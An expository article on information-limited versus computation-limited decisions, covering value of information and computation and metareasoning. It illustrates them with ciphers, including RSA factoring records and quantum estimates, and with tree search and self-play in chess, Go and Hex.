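# Information-limited and computation-limited decisions: when more thinking helps and when only observation does

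## Two reasons a decision falls short: missing information and unfinished computation

In decision theory, a choice can fall short of the best one for two reasons. The agent may lack a relevant fact, or it may have all the relevant facts but not have finished working out what they imply. A doctor who has skimmed a patient's chart may choose better after reading it properly. But if the chart lacks the one blood test that would settle the diagnosis, rereading it will not help, and the doctor needs to order the test.

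A decision is *information-limited* when even a reasoner with unlimited computation could not improve it using the same data. It is *computation-limited* when more calculation on the data already held would improve it. Most real decisions are partly both, so measuring how much of the shortfall has each cause is usually more useful than picking one label. A faster computer, a better method or another week of analysis can fix a shortfall in computation, while missing information has to come from a sensor, an experiment or the passage of time.

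Statisticians and philosophers worked out how to value an observation between the 1920s and the 1960s. Working out how to value a calculation took longer, partly because the standard theory describes an agent that gains nothing from calculating.

### Three values and two gaps

Let D stand for the data an agent holds and X for the facts that determine how well each possible act turns out. Three averages then describe the agent's position:

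- N, for "now", is the expected payoff of the act the agent would choose at present.
- R, for "reasoner", is the expected payoff of the act an unlimited reasoner would choose from D, where "unlimited" means drawing every consequence of D instantly and at no cost. In symbols, R = E[maxₐ E[U(a, X) | D]], where U(a, X) is the payoff of act a when the facts are X.
- F, for "facts", is the expected payoff of someone who knew X before choosing: F = E[maxₐ U(a, X)].

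These always stand in the order N ≤ R ≤ F. The unlimited reasoner could copy whatever the agent does, and the person who knows the facts could copy the unlimited reasoner. The whole shortfall therefore splits exactly into two parts:

F − N = (R − N) + (F − R).

The first part, R − N, is the most an agent can gain by thinking. The second part, F − R, is the most it can gain from observation once it has finished thinking.

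Suppose an insurance investigator must decide which of two drivers caused a collision. A correct answer is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. A quick look at the file gives a 60% chance of being right. A complete analysis of the same file, with every skid mark and witness statement checked against every other, gives 80%. A recording from a roadside camera would give 100%. So N is 60, R is 80 and F is 100, and the two gaps are 20 each.

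If each calculation costs 5, the first is worth doing because it raises the investigator's chance from 60% to 70%, a gain of 10. The next raises it only from 70% to 75%, a gain of 5, so she would break even and may as well stop. She stops at 70%, with half of the first gap still open, and she is right to. A decision can be computation-limited without anyone having made a mistake, because the missing calculation may cost as much as it would bring in. If the cost of a calculation fell to 1, she would do the next one and perhaps more, but she could not get past 80% however low the cost fell.

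Observation can replace unfinished thinking. The camera recording is worth 20 to an investigator who has completed her analysis but 30 to one who has stopped at 70%, because seeing the answer removes the need to finish the analysis. Thinking about the file, however, can never supply the information in the recording.

### What an observation is worth

In a 1966 paper on information value theory, Ronald Howard, an American engineer and a founder of decision analysis, introduced the usual measure of the gap left by missing information. The *value of information* is the expected gain from making an observation before deciding. Howard's example was a builder preparing a sealed bid, who wonders how much it would be worth to learn the lowest rival bid in advance.

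In a simplified version, the work will cost the builder 500, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 900 or 1,200. Bidding just under 900 wins for certain and earns about 400. Bidding just under 1,200 earns about 700 but wins only half the time, for an average of 350. Without more information, the builder therefore bids low and expects 400. A builder who knew the rival's bid would earn 400 or 700 with equal probability, an average of 550. The information is worth the difference, 150, so the builder should pay no more than that for it. If the tender documents contain no clue to the rival's bid, studying them for another month would not gain the builder any of the 150.

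An observation has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose a new witness could either raise the investigator's confidence in the first driver's guilt from 80% to 90% or lower it to 70%. The investigator will name the first driver either way, so the testimony has no value for this decision.

Can information have negative value? I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that under standard assumptions it cannot: the expected utility of deciding after a free observation is never lower than that of deciding at once. The proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents it as a matter of the order of two operations. Let the possible results of an experiment be e₁, e₂ and so on, and let g(k, j) be the probability of result eₖ multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. An agent who chooses now must pick one act for all results, and gets

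maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

An agent who waits can pick the best act for each result separately, and gets

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

The agent who looks can always ignore the result and take the act the hasty agent chose. The best act for each result therefore does at least as well as that act, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger whenever some result with positive probability would make a different act better.

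Others made Good's argument before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had a proof in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). His proof is geometrical. When expected utility is plotted against the probability p of an uncertain proposition, each act gives a straight line. The best available act at each value of p lies on the upper edge of these lines, which bends upwards. An observation replaces p with a higher or a lower probability, and these two average to p. Because the edge bends upwards, the average expected utility at the two new probabilities is at least the expected utility at p. Skyrms points out that Ramsey did not require the observation to settle the proposition, only to shift its probability.

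Skyrms lists several assumptions on which the theorem depends. The observation must be free, and it must not change the facts or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates this second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, charged with keeping a match dry, lights it to make sure. The agent must also expect to revise its probabilities in the standard Bayesian way (replacing each with its probability given the result) and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into believing the opposite of the result has no reason to want the observation.

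Good's theorem also assumes the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the agent's act has no bearing on how likely the background facts are. The theorem fails under *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing in it otherwise. An open box holds $1,000. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is inside. If the player is offered a free look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer, the evidential reasoner knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Since taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, it refuses to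 look.

Knowledge can also hurt the person who has it because of how other people respond. If everyone knows that a trader has seen tomorrow's prices, nobody will trade with them. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that, generically, every game can have negative marginal value of information unless one restricts in advance how the game may change. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

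These objections limit the theorem but leave its main use intact. When the object of study, such as the weather or a planet's orbit, neither reacts to the observation nor depends on the observer's choice, free information cannot hurt a competent agent on average. This holds for any utility function, which is one reason to count information as a *convergent instrumental goal*, a means to a wide range of final goals. The theorem needs more care in markets, negotiations and elections, where these conditions can fail.

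### What a calculation is worth

The agent in Good's proof is an ideal Bayesian, whose probabilities already reflect everything its evidence implies. It is therefore certain of every mathematical truth, including the trillionth decimal digit of pi. If it had to bet on that digit, calculating it first would not change the bet, and by Good's condition an experiment that cannot change the act is worth nothing. N therefore equals R for the ideal Bayesian, so the first gap is zero.

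A *bounded agent*, one with limited time and computing power, does not know everything its data imply. Before calculating, it might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, and it would then gain a lot from calculating if the bet were large. Good saw the need for a theory of such agents well before his theorem. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) recount in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* that in 1952 he distinguished Type I rationality, which obeys the axioms of decision theory however much time and computing power inference takes, from Type II rationality, which takes those demands into account.

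Good's proof carries over to thinking with little change. Skyrms considers an agent that expects to think but not to observe anything new. The argument requires only that the agent trust its own thinking, in the sense that its present probability for a claim, given that it will end up with probability 0.8 for that claim, is also 0.8. An agent that meets this condition expects its final probabilities to average out to its present ones. Because Ramsey's curve is convex, it follows that thinking never lowers expected utility if it takes no time or other resources, and the same is true of observation. A person who suspects that in a long deliberation they will only talk themselves into what they already want does not meet the condition, and more thought may be useless or harmful for them.

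Horvitz and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for computers in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Using one unnecessarily could lead to a long hospital stay and pneumonia, but if she needs one and doesn't get it, she risks cardiac arrest. The program has her symptoms and a large network of medical probabilities, but calculating the probability of respiratory failure from them takes time, and she may be getting worse while the program runs.

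Let φ be the probability of respiratory failure that the program would report if it could finish. Partway through, the program has only a probability distribution over φ. Horvitz and colleagues define the *expected value of perfect computation* as the average utility of choosing with φ known, minus the utility of choosing now using the distribution's mean. This difference is the program's estimate of the first gap, made before the calculation is finished.

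Illustrative numbers show both gaps in this case. Suppose ventilation scores 60 whether or not the patient is in failure, while withholding it scores 100 if she is not in failure and 0 if she is. Ventilation is then the better choice whenever the probability of failure exceeds 40%. Suppose also that the half-finished calculation leaves φ equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The mean is 50%, so a program forced to act now recommends the ventilator and scores 60. If it could finish, half the time it would find 20%, withhold the ventilator and expect 80, and the other half it would find 80%, ventilate and score 60. The average is 70, so finishing adds 10 points. The program would still have only a probability, whereas a test that revealed her true condition would allow the right choice every time, for an average of 80. The test therefore adds another 10 points, which running the program for longer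 could not provide.

Finishing is worth 10 only if it costs nothing, and here delay may cost the patient a great deal. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, put the cost into the definition in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book of the same year. The *value of computation* is the expected gain in a decision from a further calculation, less the cost of that calculation. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, gives the formula for a computation S that ends in action:

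V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|), where Δ(S) = U(α_S) − U(α).

Here α is the act the agent would choose now, α_S is the act it would choose after the computation, |S| is the time the computation takes and TC is the cost of that time. The agent does not know these utilities in advance, so it works with their expected values. If the computation does not change the choice, α_S and α are the same act, Δ(S) is zero and the agent has only lost time. The ideal rule is therefore to keep performing the computation with the highest value until every remaining one has negative value, and then act. For the investigator with the collision file, the first calculation has a value of 10 − 5 = 5 and the next 5 − 5 = 0.

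### When to stop thinking

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which calculations to perform and when to stop. The obvious shortcut is to judge each calculation as if it were the last. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues note that this one-step rule is optimal when each calculation improves the decision less than the one before. Otherwise it stops too early. Suppose the investigator's first calculation costs 5 and gains nothing by itself, but the second, also costing 5, uses its result and raises her chance from 60% to 80%. Together they cost 10 and gain 20. Under the one-step rule, she would reject the first calculation because it loses 5 by itself, and so would never reach the second. Callaway and colleagues describe the same problem for an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may be too weak to show that a city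 is safe, while two or more would be enough.

Their method estimates the value of thinking from two quantities that are easier to compute: the benefit of one more step and the benefit of knowing everything the computations could ever reveal. The true gain from continuing must lie between them, provided that decisions improve steadily with more computation. In one experiment, an agent had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. It could first deliberate up to 29 times, each time receiving a noisy hint in exchange for a small deduction from its score. The method came within about 5% of the best possible policy at every deduction size tested, and it beat the one-step rule by 20% on average wherever the best policy deliberated more than once. When the deduction was very small, the benefit of complete knowledge predicted the value of another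 step better than the immediate benefit did, but when the deduction was relatively large, only the immediate benefit mattered.

Callaway and colleagues call the upper limit the "value of perfect information", but they mean a different quantity from Howard's. In the tornado problem, perfect information means knowing the exact *probability* that each city will suffer serious damage. Endless simulation would give that probability if the model behind it were right, but it would not show whether the tornado will actually hit the city. Their limit therefore concerns unfinished computation, while Howard's builder would be paying for missing information.

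Deciding how long to think also takes thought. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, studies agents that must plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. It proves that choosing optimally between thinking and acting is harder than the planning problem itself, though at most polynomially harder. An agent without enough computation to finish its plan therefore can't work out the ideal moment to stop planning either. Budgeting for that extra work would be another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues avoid this regress by having the agent estimate at each step whether more thinking is worthwhile, on the assumption that it will never think again afterwards. Because the agent repeats the estimate at every step, it can still think again later. Any real agent has to end the regress with some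 rule that takes little computation. Part of what remains of the first gap will therefore be due to poor stopping as well as to limited computation.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, proposes analysing metareasoning as a whole in terms of the value of information, so that a step of thought counts as an observation of what one's own reasoning will yield. The analogy works well for deciding when to stop, but not for describing what each activity can reach, because thinking converges on R, while observation can continue towards F.

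### Why processing cannot create information

Information theory gives the ceiling at R a precise form. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) between an unknown X and some data Y is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, in bits. Suppose someone processes Y into a result Z, by any method at all, without consulting X again. The three then form a chain, X → Y → Z, and the *data-processing inequality* is the theorem that

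I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing data cannot increase the information it carries about an unknown. If X is the unknown, Y is the data, and Z is the result of processing Y, then the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X equals I(X; Y), the information in Y alone, because Z is computed only from Y and adds nothing once Y is known. The same joint information also equals I(X; Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

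In the collision case, suppose each driver was equally likely to be at fault before anyone opened the file. Learning which driver was at fault would then provide one bit of information. A verdict that is right 80% of the time, whichever driver is at fault, provides about 0.28 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03. If the file supports no verdict better than the 80% one, it contains about 0.28 bits about who was at fault. The hurried investigator, who is right 60% of the time, misses most of that information, and even a perfect investigator could not get more from the file.

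The inequality does not account for the effort of computation. A page of equations may contain all the information needed to determine an answer, even though calculating it would take longer than anyone has. The theorem therefore limits what thinking can achieve, but does not establish how close an agent with limited computation can get to that limit. It also applies to *all* the data used in the processing. When software sharpens a blurred photograph of a face, any correct detail it adds comes from the many other faces used to develop the program, which are as much a part of its data as the photograph.

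For numerical predictions the same ceiling appears as *irreducible error*, the prediction error that remains for the best possible predictor using a given set of inputs. If m(Y) is the average value of X among cases with inputs Y, then the expected squared error of any predictor f splits in two:

E[(X − f(Y))²] = E[(X − m(Y))²] + E[(m(Y) − f(Y))²].

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which no choice of f affects. The second is the extra error from using f instead of the best predictor. The first term is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. For example, when a child's adult height is forecast from the parents' heights, adding the child's own height at age ten as an input lowers the irreducible error.

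Not all of the second term is unfinished computation. People have to estimate the function m from past cases, and with only fifty cases even an unlimited reasoner will estimate it imperfectly. More cases would reduce that part of the error but more thought would not, so it counts as missing information even though it is part of the reducible term.

### The test

A decision is computation-limited if a reasoner with unlimited computation and the same data would choose better. The size of that improvement is the first gap. If such a reasoner would not choose better, only a new observation can help.

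"The same data" means all the information the agent has, including background knowledge, memory, past cases and, for a trained program, whatever it retains from training. The unlimited reasoner must also start from the same prior probabilities, since two unlimited reasoners with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same data. "Better" means better on average, so a gambler who wins a foolish bet has not outperformed an unlimited reasoner who declined it.

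No unlimited reasoner is available to consult, so the evidence about whether a decision is limited by information or by computation is usually indirect. If someone later extracts a better answer from the same data, that shows the earlier decision was computation-limited. A long record of failure is weaker evidence that a decision is information-limited, because performance that stops improving as computation grows may have reached either the ceiling at R or the limit of a poor method, and the two can look identical. Stronger evidence would be a mathematical proof that the data do not determine the answer, or two cases with identical data and different outcomes.

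## Secret messages: a cipher no computation can break and one that computation can

Ciphers give nearly pure examples of both gaps. No amount of computation helps an eavesdropper read a message encrypted with a *one-time pad*. If the sender used RSA, which protects much of online banking and the web, she already has all the information she needs to read the message but not the time to work it out.

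### The one-time pad

Suppose a commander must prepare for an attack by sea or by air. She intercepts an encrypted enemy message that she knows is either SEA or AIR. The sender and receiver share a key of three letters drawn at random. They number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, and the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at 0 after 25. With the key KRB, SEA becomes CVB. The first letter is C because S (18) plus K (10) makes 28, which wraps round to 2. The receiver subtracts the key to recover SEA.

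The commander sees only CVB, which could be SEA encrypted with the key KRB or AIR encrypted with the key CNK. Each of the 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings has exactly one key that turns it into CVB, and the sender was equally likely to draw any key. The chance of seeing CVB was therefore 1 in 17,576 whatever the message was. A laptop could try every key in less than a second, but it would list every three-letter string exactly once, including SEA, AIR, FOG and QXZ.

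The ciphertext carries zero bits of information about the message. If all strings were equally likely before the interception, they remain so afterward. If the commander already thought an attack by sea 70% likely, she should still think so. Suppose the right preparation is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Then N and R are both 70, and F is 100. To gain any of the missing 30 points, she has to steal the key or send out a scout.

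Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, called this property perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He also proved that it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so long messages need long keys. The users must never reuse a key. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other to cancel it out. This leaves the difference between the two messages, and few pairs of sensible English texts have any given difference.

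### RSA

An RSA user picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. Anyone can then encrypt a number m by raising it to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by n. To decrypt, the user raises the result to a private power d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. If e = 7, then d can be 43, because 7 × 43 = 301, which is one more than 5 × 60. The message 2 becomes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 77. Raising 51 to the power 43 and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

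Anyone who knows the primes can find d easily, and n has only one pair of prime factors. The public key therefore fully determines the private key. If the commander's enemy had used RSA, an unlimited reasoner could have read the message at once, so R would be 100 instead of 70. N would still be 70 for a commander who could not factor n. (The sender must add random padding to the message first. Otherwise she could encrypt SEA and AIR herself with the public key and see which one matched.)

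The general number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, factors a number n by finding two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 77, the numbers 9 and 2 work, since their squares, 81 and 4, both leave remainder 4. Then 9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2) = 7 × 11, which gives the factors. Such pairs are hard to find when n is large, so programs collect billions of partial matches, a step called sieving, and then solve a huge system of equations to combine them into a pair that works.

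The largest number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored is RSA-896, a challenge number with 896 binary digits (bits). Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored it in September 2026 with help from the company's Claude model. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring records, the job took ten days on up to 2,048 graphics chips (GPUs), or about 30 GPU-years.

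Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition had factored the 862-bit RSA-260, whose name counts decimal digits rather than bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the cost at about 4,900 GPU-days, or roughly $414,000. At the same price per GPU-day, RSA-896 would have cost about $900,000, although Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that Weis used idle chips. Lu and a set of AI coding agents adapted existing software to run on GPUs rather than inventing a new algorithm. By Lu's account, this made the sieving about ten times cheaper than the previous public state of the art.

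RSA keys in common use have 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. This extrapolation from the sieve's theoretical running time gives only an order of magnitude, because it ignores practical obstacles such as memory.

It also assumes that nobody finds a better method, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In 1994 Peter Shor published a factoring algorithm for quantum computers whose workload grows far more slowly with the length of the number than that of known methods for ordinary computers. Quantum computers are error-prone, so most of their resources go into using many noisy *qubits* (quantum bits) to imitate a few reliable ones. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that breaking a 2,048-bit key would require 20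 million noisy qubits. Craig Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), with about 1,400 reliable qubits performing 6.5 billion of the most resource-intensive operations.

Two later estimates are lower still. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates 100,000 qubits, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimates 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. Both assume different hardware from Gidney's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others and would need nearly a month. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a larger machine with simpler connections would probably be easier to build. None of these machines exists yet, and *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number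 factored with Shor's algorithm.

In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers, but they remain unsupported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that the new cryptographic results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned a different family of ciphers. Two days later the US National Security Agency urged government agencies to upgrade their encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a joint statement in which US agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

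Eavesdroppers are already preparing for better methods. CBS News describes a strategy called "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", in which intelligence agencies store messages they can't read in the hope that future computers will break them. This makes sense for RSA, but a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad would be useless without the key, no matter how much computers improved.

### When an observation saves computation

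An eavesdropper can sometimes replace part of the calculation with observations. In 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy described an attack on RSA without padding. The attacker first has a device that holds the private key apply it to billions of chosen numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that for a 2,048-bit key the results reduce the work from about 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰, a factor of about four million. The researchers' paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

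The researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) puts the computation at 1,380 years on a single processor core, compared with 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years for factoring a key of that size. The attack lets the attacker forge signatures without learning the primes.

The device's answers contain no new information in Shannon's sense, because a reasoner with unlimited computation could calculate them all from the public key, so they are useful only to reasoners with limited computation.

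### Unicity distance

A *simple substitution cipher* replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout the message. If the message is short, several readings fit, and no amount of computation can choose between them with certainty. Once the message is long enough, only one reading fits, and the eavesdropper needs only computation to find it. Shannon's *unicity distance* is the message length at which only one reading remains.

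There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the key takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits. The eavesdropper gets these bits from the predictability of English. If every string of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because most strings are nonsense and a reader can often guess the next letter. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of the language.

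Suppose the eavesdropper tries every key on a ciphertext of n letters. A wrong key usually produces gibberish, but about one random string in 2^(3.2n) happens to read as English. The expected number of wrong keys that give a plausible message is therefore about

2^(88.4 − 3.2n).

With 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys remain, but with 40, the chance that any remain is about one in 800 billion. The expected number falls to one at 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters, which is the unicity distance. This is an approximation, partly because a text of 28 letters won't contain the whole alphabet, and keys that differ only in the missing letters give the same reading.

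Beyond 28 letters, the remaining problem is computation. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try them all, yet people solve these ciphers with a pencil by looking for common letters and familiar word endings. The number of possible keys is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking a problem requires. Solvers also find 200 letters much easier than 30, even though 30 are enough in principle, because patterns are clearer in a longer text.

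The same arithmetic applies to the other two ciphers. Each extra letter in a one-time pad message adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the eavesdropper never has enough redundancy to determine the key, and the unicity distance is infinite. If the users encrypt two long messages with the same key, the redundancy doubles to 6.4 bits per letter of key, which exceeds the key's 4.7 bits, so the two ciphertexts will normally determine both messages. With RSA, an eavesdropper who has enough computing power can work out the private key from the public key before seeing any message.

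### Pseudorandomness

One-time pads are inconvenient because the users need as much secret key as they will ever have text to send. A common substitute is a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random *seed* into a much longer string that looks random. Two people who share a 256-bit seed can each run the program and use its output as their pad. By the unicity formula, an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could identify the seed from the ciphertext of about 256 / 3.2 = 80 letters of English. An eavesdropper with limited computation who had to try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds would never finish.

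Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao made the idea of "looking random" precise in the early 1980s. Let G(s) be the generator's output from a random seed s, and let r be a truly random string of the same length. A test T is any program that reads a string and answers 1 for "random" or 0 for "not random". The generator is secure if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

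|Pr[T(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[T(r) = 1]|

is negligibly small. The two sources are then *computationally indistinguishable*. "Reasonable" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length.

The restriction to reasonable running times is essential. Consider a toy generator that stretches 20 bits into 40. It can produce at most 2²⁰ strings, about a million, out of roughly a trillion 40-bit strings. An observer who can run the generator on every seed can almost always tell its output from a truly random string, which has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being on the list. If she can try only a thousand seeds and knows no better method, she will usually find no match and have no grounds for concluding that the string came from the generator.

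A generator by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub connects this idea to factoring. It repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by n, and outputs 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. With n = 77 and a starting value of 25, the remainders run 25, 9, 4, 16 and then 25 again, so the output repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 and is easy to predict. But when n is the product of two suitable large primes, any efficient way of telling the output from coin tosses could be used to factor n efficiently, so the generator is secure if factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure without an assumption of this kind.

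Now suppose a gambler has a long record of past bits from two boxes and bets on the next bit from each. One box contains a radioactive source that produces truly random bits, and the other runs a secure generator. She will be right about half the time with either box, and no test she has time to run will tell her which is which. A reasoner with unlimited computation would do no better on the first box, but it could work out the second box's seed from the record and predict every later bit.

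Whether the second box is random therefore depends on the observer's computing power. By the data-processing inequality, a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed contain at most 256 bits of information, but to the gambler they are as unpredictable as a million coin tosses. Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computation, while some newer measures count only the information that an observer with limited computation can extract.

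## Chess, Go and poker: what computation buys when the rules are known

A chess position, like an RSA public key, already determines the answer to every question about it. The rules fix which moves are legal and which final positions are wins, losses or draws, so a player can work out where any sequence of moves leads without playing it. The rules therefore serve as a perfect *simulator*, a program that reproduces a system well enough for trials in it to replace trials in the world. Scientists seldom have a simulator this good, because their models of cells and proteins are only approximate.

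A chess player can't tell from the rules what a particular opponent will do, but can manage without knowing. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that in every position of a finite game of this kind, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A player with unlimited computation could work out which is true and find a move that secures the best result that can be guaranteed. For a player who wants that result, R equals F, and the whole shortfall comes from unfinished computation.

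### Tree search

A chess program chooses its move by *tree search*. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. If it could follow every line to the end of the game, it would score the final positions by the rules and work backwards, giving each position the value of the best move for the side to play. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black can either draw or lose, so A is worth a draw. After B, Black can either win or lose, so B is worth a loss to White. White should play A, even though B would win against a careless opponent.

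No program can follow every line of a chess game. White and Black can play their first moves in 400 ways, and their first two moves each in 197,281 ways. Programs therefore stop at some depth and estimate who is winning. They also skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Once a program has found that move A secures a draw for White and that Black has a winning reply to move B, it can skip the other replies to B.

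Stockfish, a free chess program and the strongest in most competitions, skips nearly all possible lines of play. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements from its developers, version 17 examined about 631,000 positions to reach a nominal depth of 20 half-moves from the starting position, roughly as many as if it had considered only two moves at each step. Version 9 examined 6.7 million positions to reach the same depth.

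### Self-play

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network guides a tree search. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the program stores the network's probability for the move, the number of visits so far, and the move's average value for each branch of the tree.

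Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows branches that have a high average, or a high probability and few visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the program updates the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. By the end of the search, most of the visits had gone to moves that still looked good after the opponent's best replies.

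The program trains the network by playing both sides of a game. Silver and colleagues (2017) describe this procedure for AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess. When the game ends, the rules give a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those the search produced, and its predictions of the result come closer to the actual result. The improved network strengthens the next search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

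AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that it then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. Self-play added no information about Go beyond the rules, but it turned the rules into a form that a program could use in less than half a second.

Even after training, AlphaGo Zero played much better when it searched. Strength in Go and chess is usually measured in *Elo* points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 above can expect about 91%. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability. If those ratings are taken at face value, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against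 the full program. It was still nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, a professional player, in 2015.

### Returns to more search

Around 1980 Ken Thompson estimated that his chess machine Belle gained about 100 rating points each time its speed doubled. The gain per doubling shrinks as search increases. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a modern self-trained program at 1,658 points without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Those searches took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling.

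When searches are small, the gain from each doubling can rise before it falls. Blass, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, cites matches in which Stockfish gained only 40 points when its search grew from 100 positions to 200, but 286 when it grew from 3,125 to 6,250. This exposes a weakness in the one-step rule for deciding when to stop computing, since a program that estimated the value of computation from its first doubling would have badly underestimated the later ones.

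Stronger programs gain less from extra time than weaker ones. In the *time odds matches*, a set of tests on an enthusiast's website, Stockfish 14 gained 38 rating points when its thinking time rose from one second per move to two, and 84% of the games were draws. Dragon 2.0, a slightly weaker program, gained 68 points, and 73% of its games were draws.

A better method can replace a lot of computing time. In fast games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well, according to *Useful data*. In slower games, where the time limit is six times longer, it needs about sixteen times as long as Stockfish 17. Extra time was therefore helping Stockfish 14 less and less partly because of its own methods, since Stockfish 17 could find better moves in the same positions.

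Hex allows a cleaner measurement, because researchers know what perfect play is on small boards. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards this small.

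Between random play and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones notes that a player with twice as much computation would also win exactly two thirds of the time in a very simple game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computation and the highest number wins. He says the similarity may be a coincidence. Each one-step increase in board width multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

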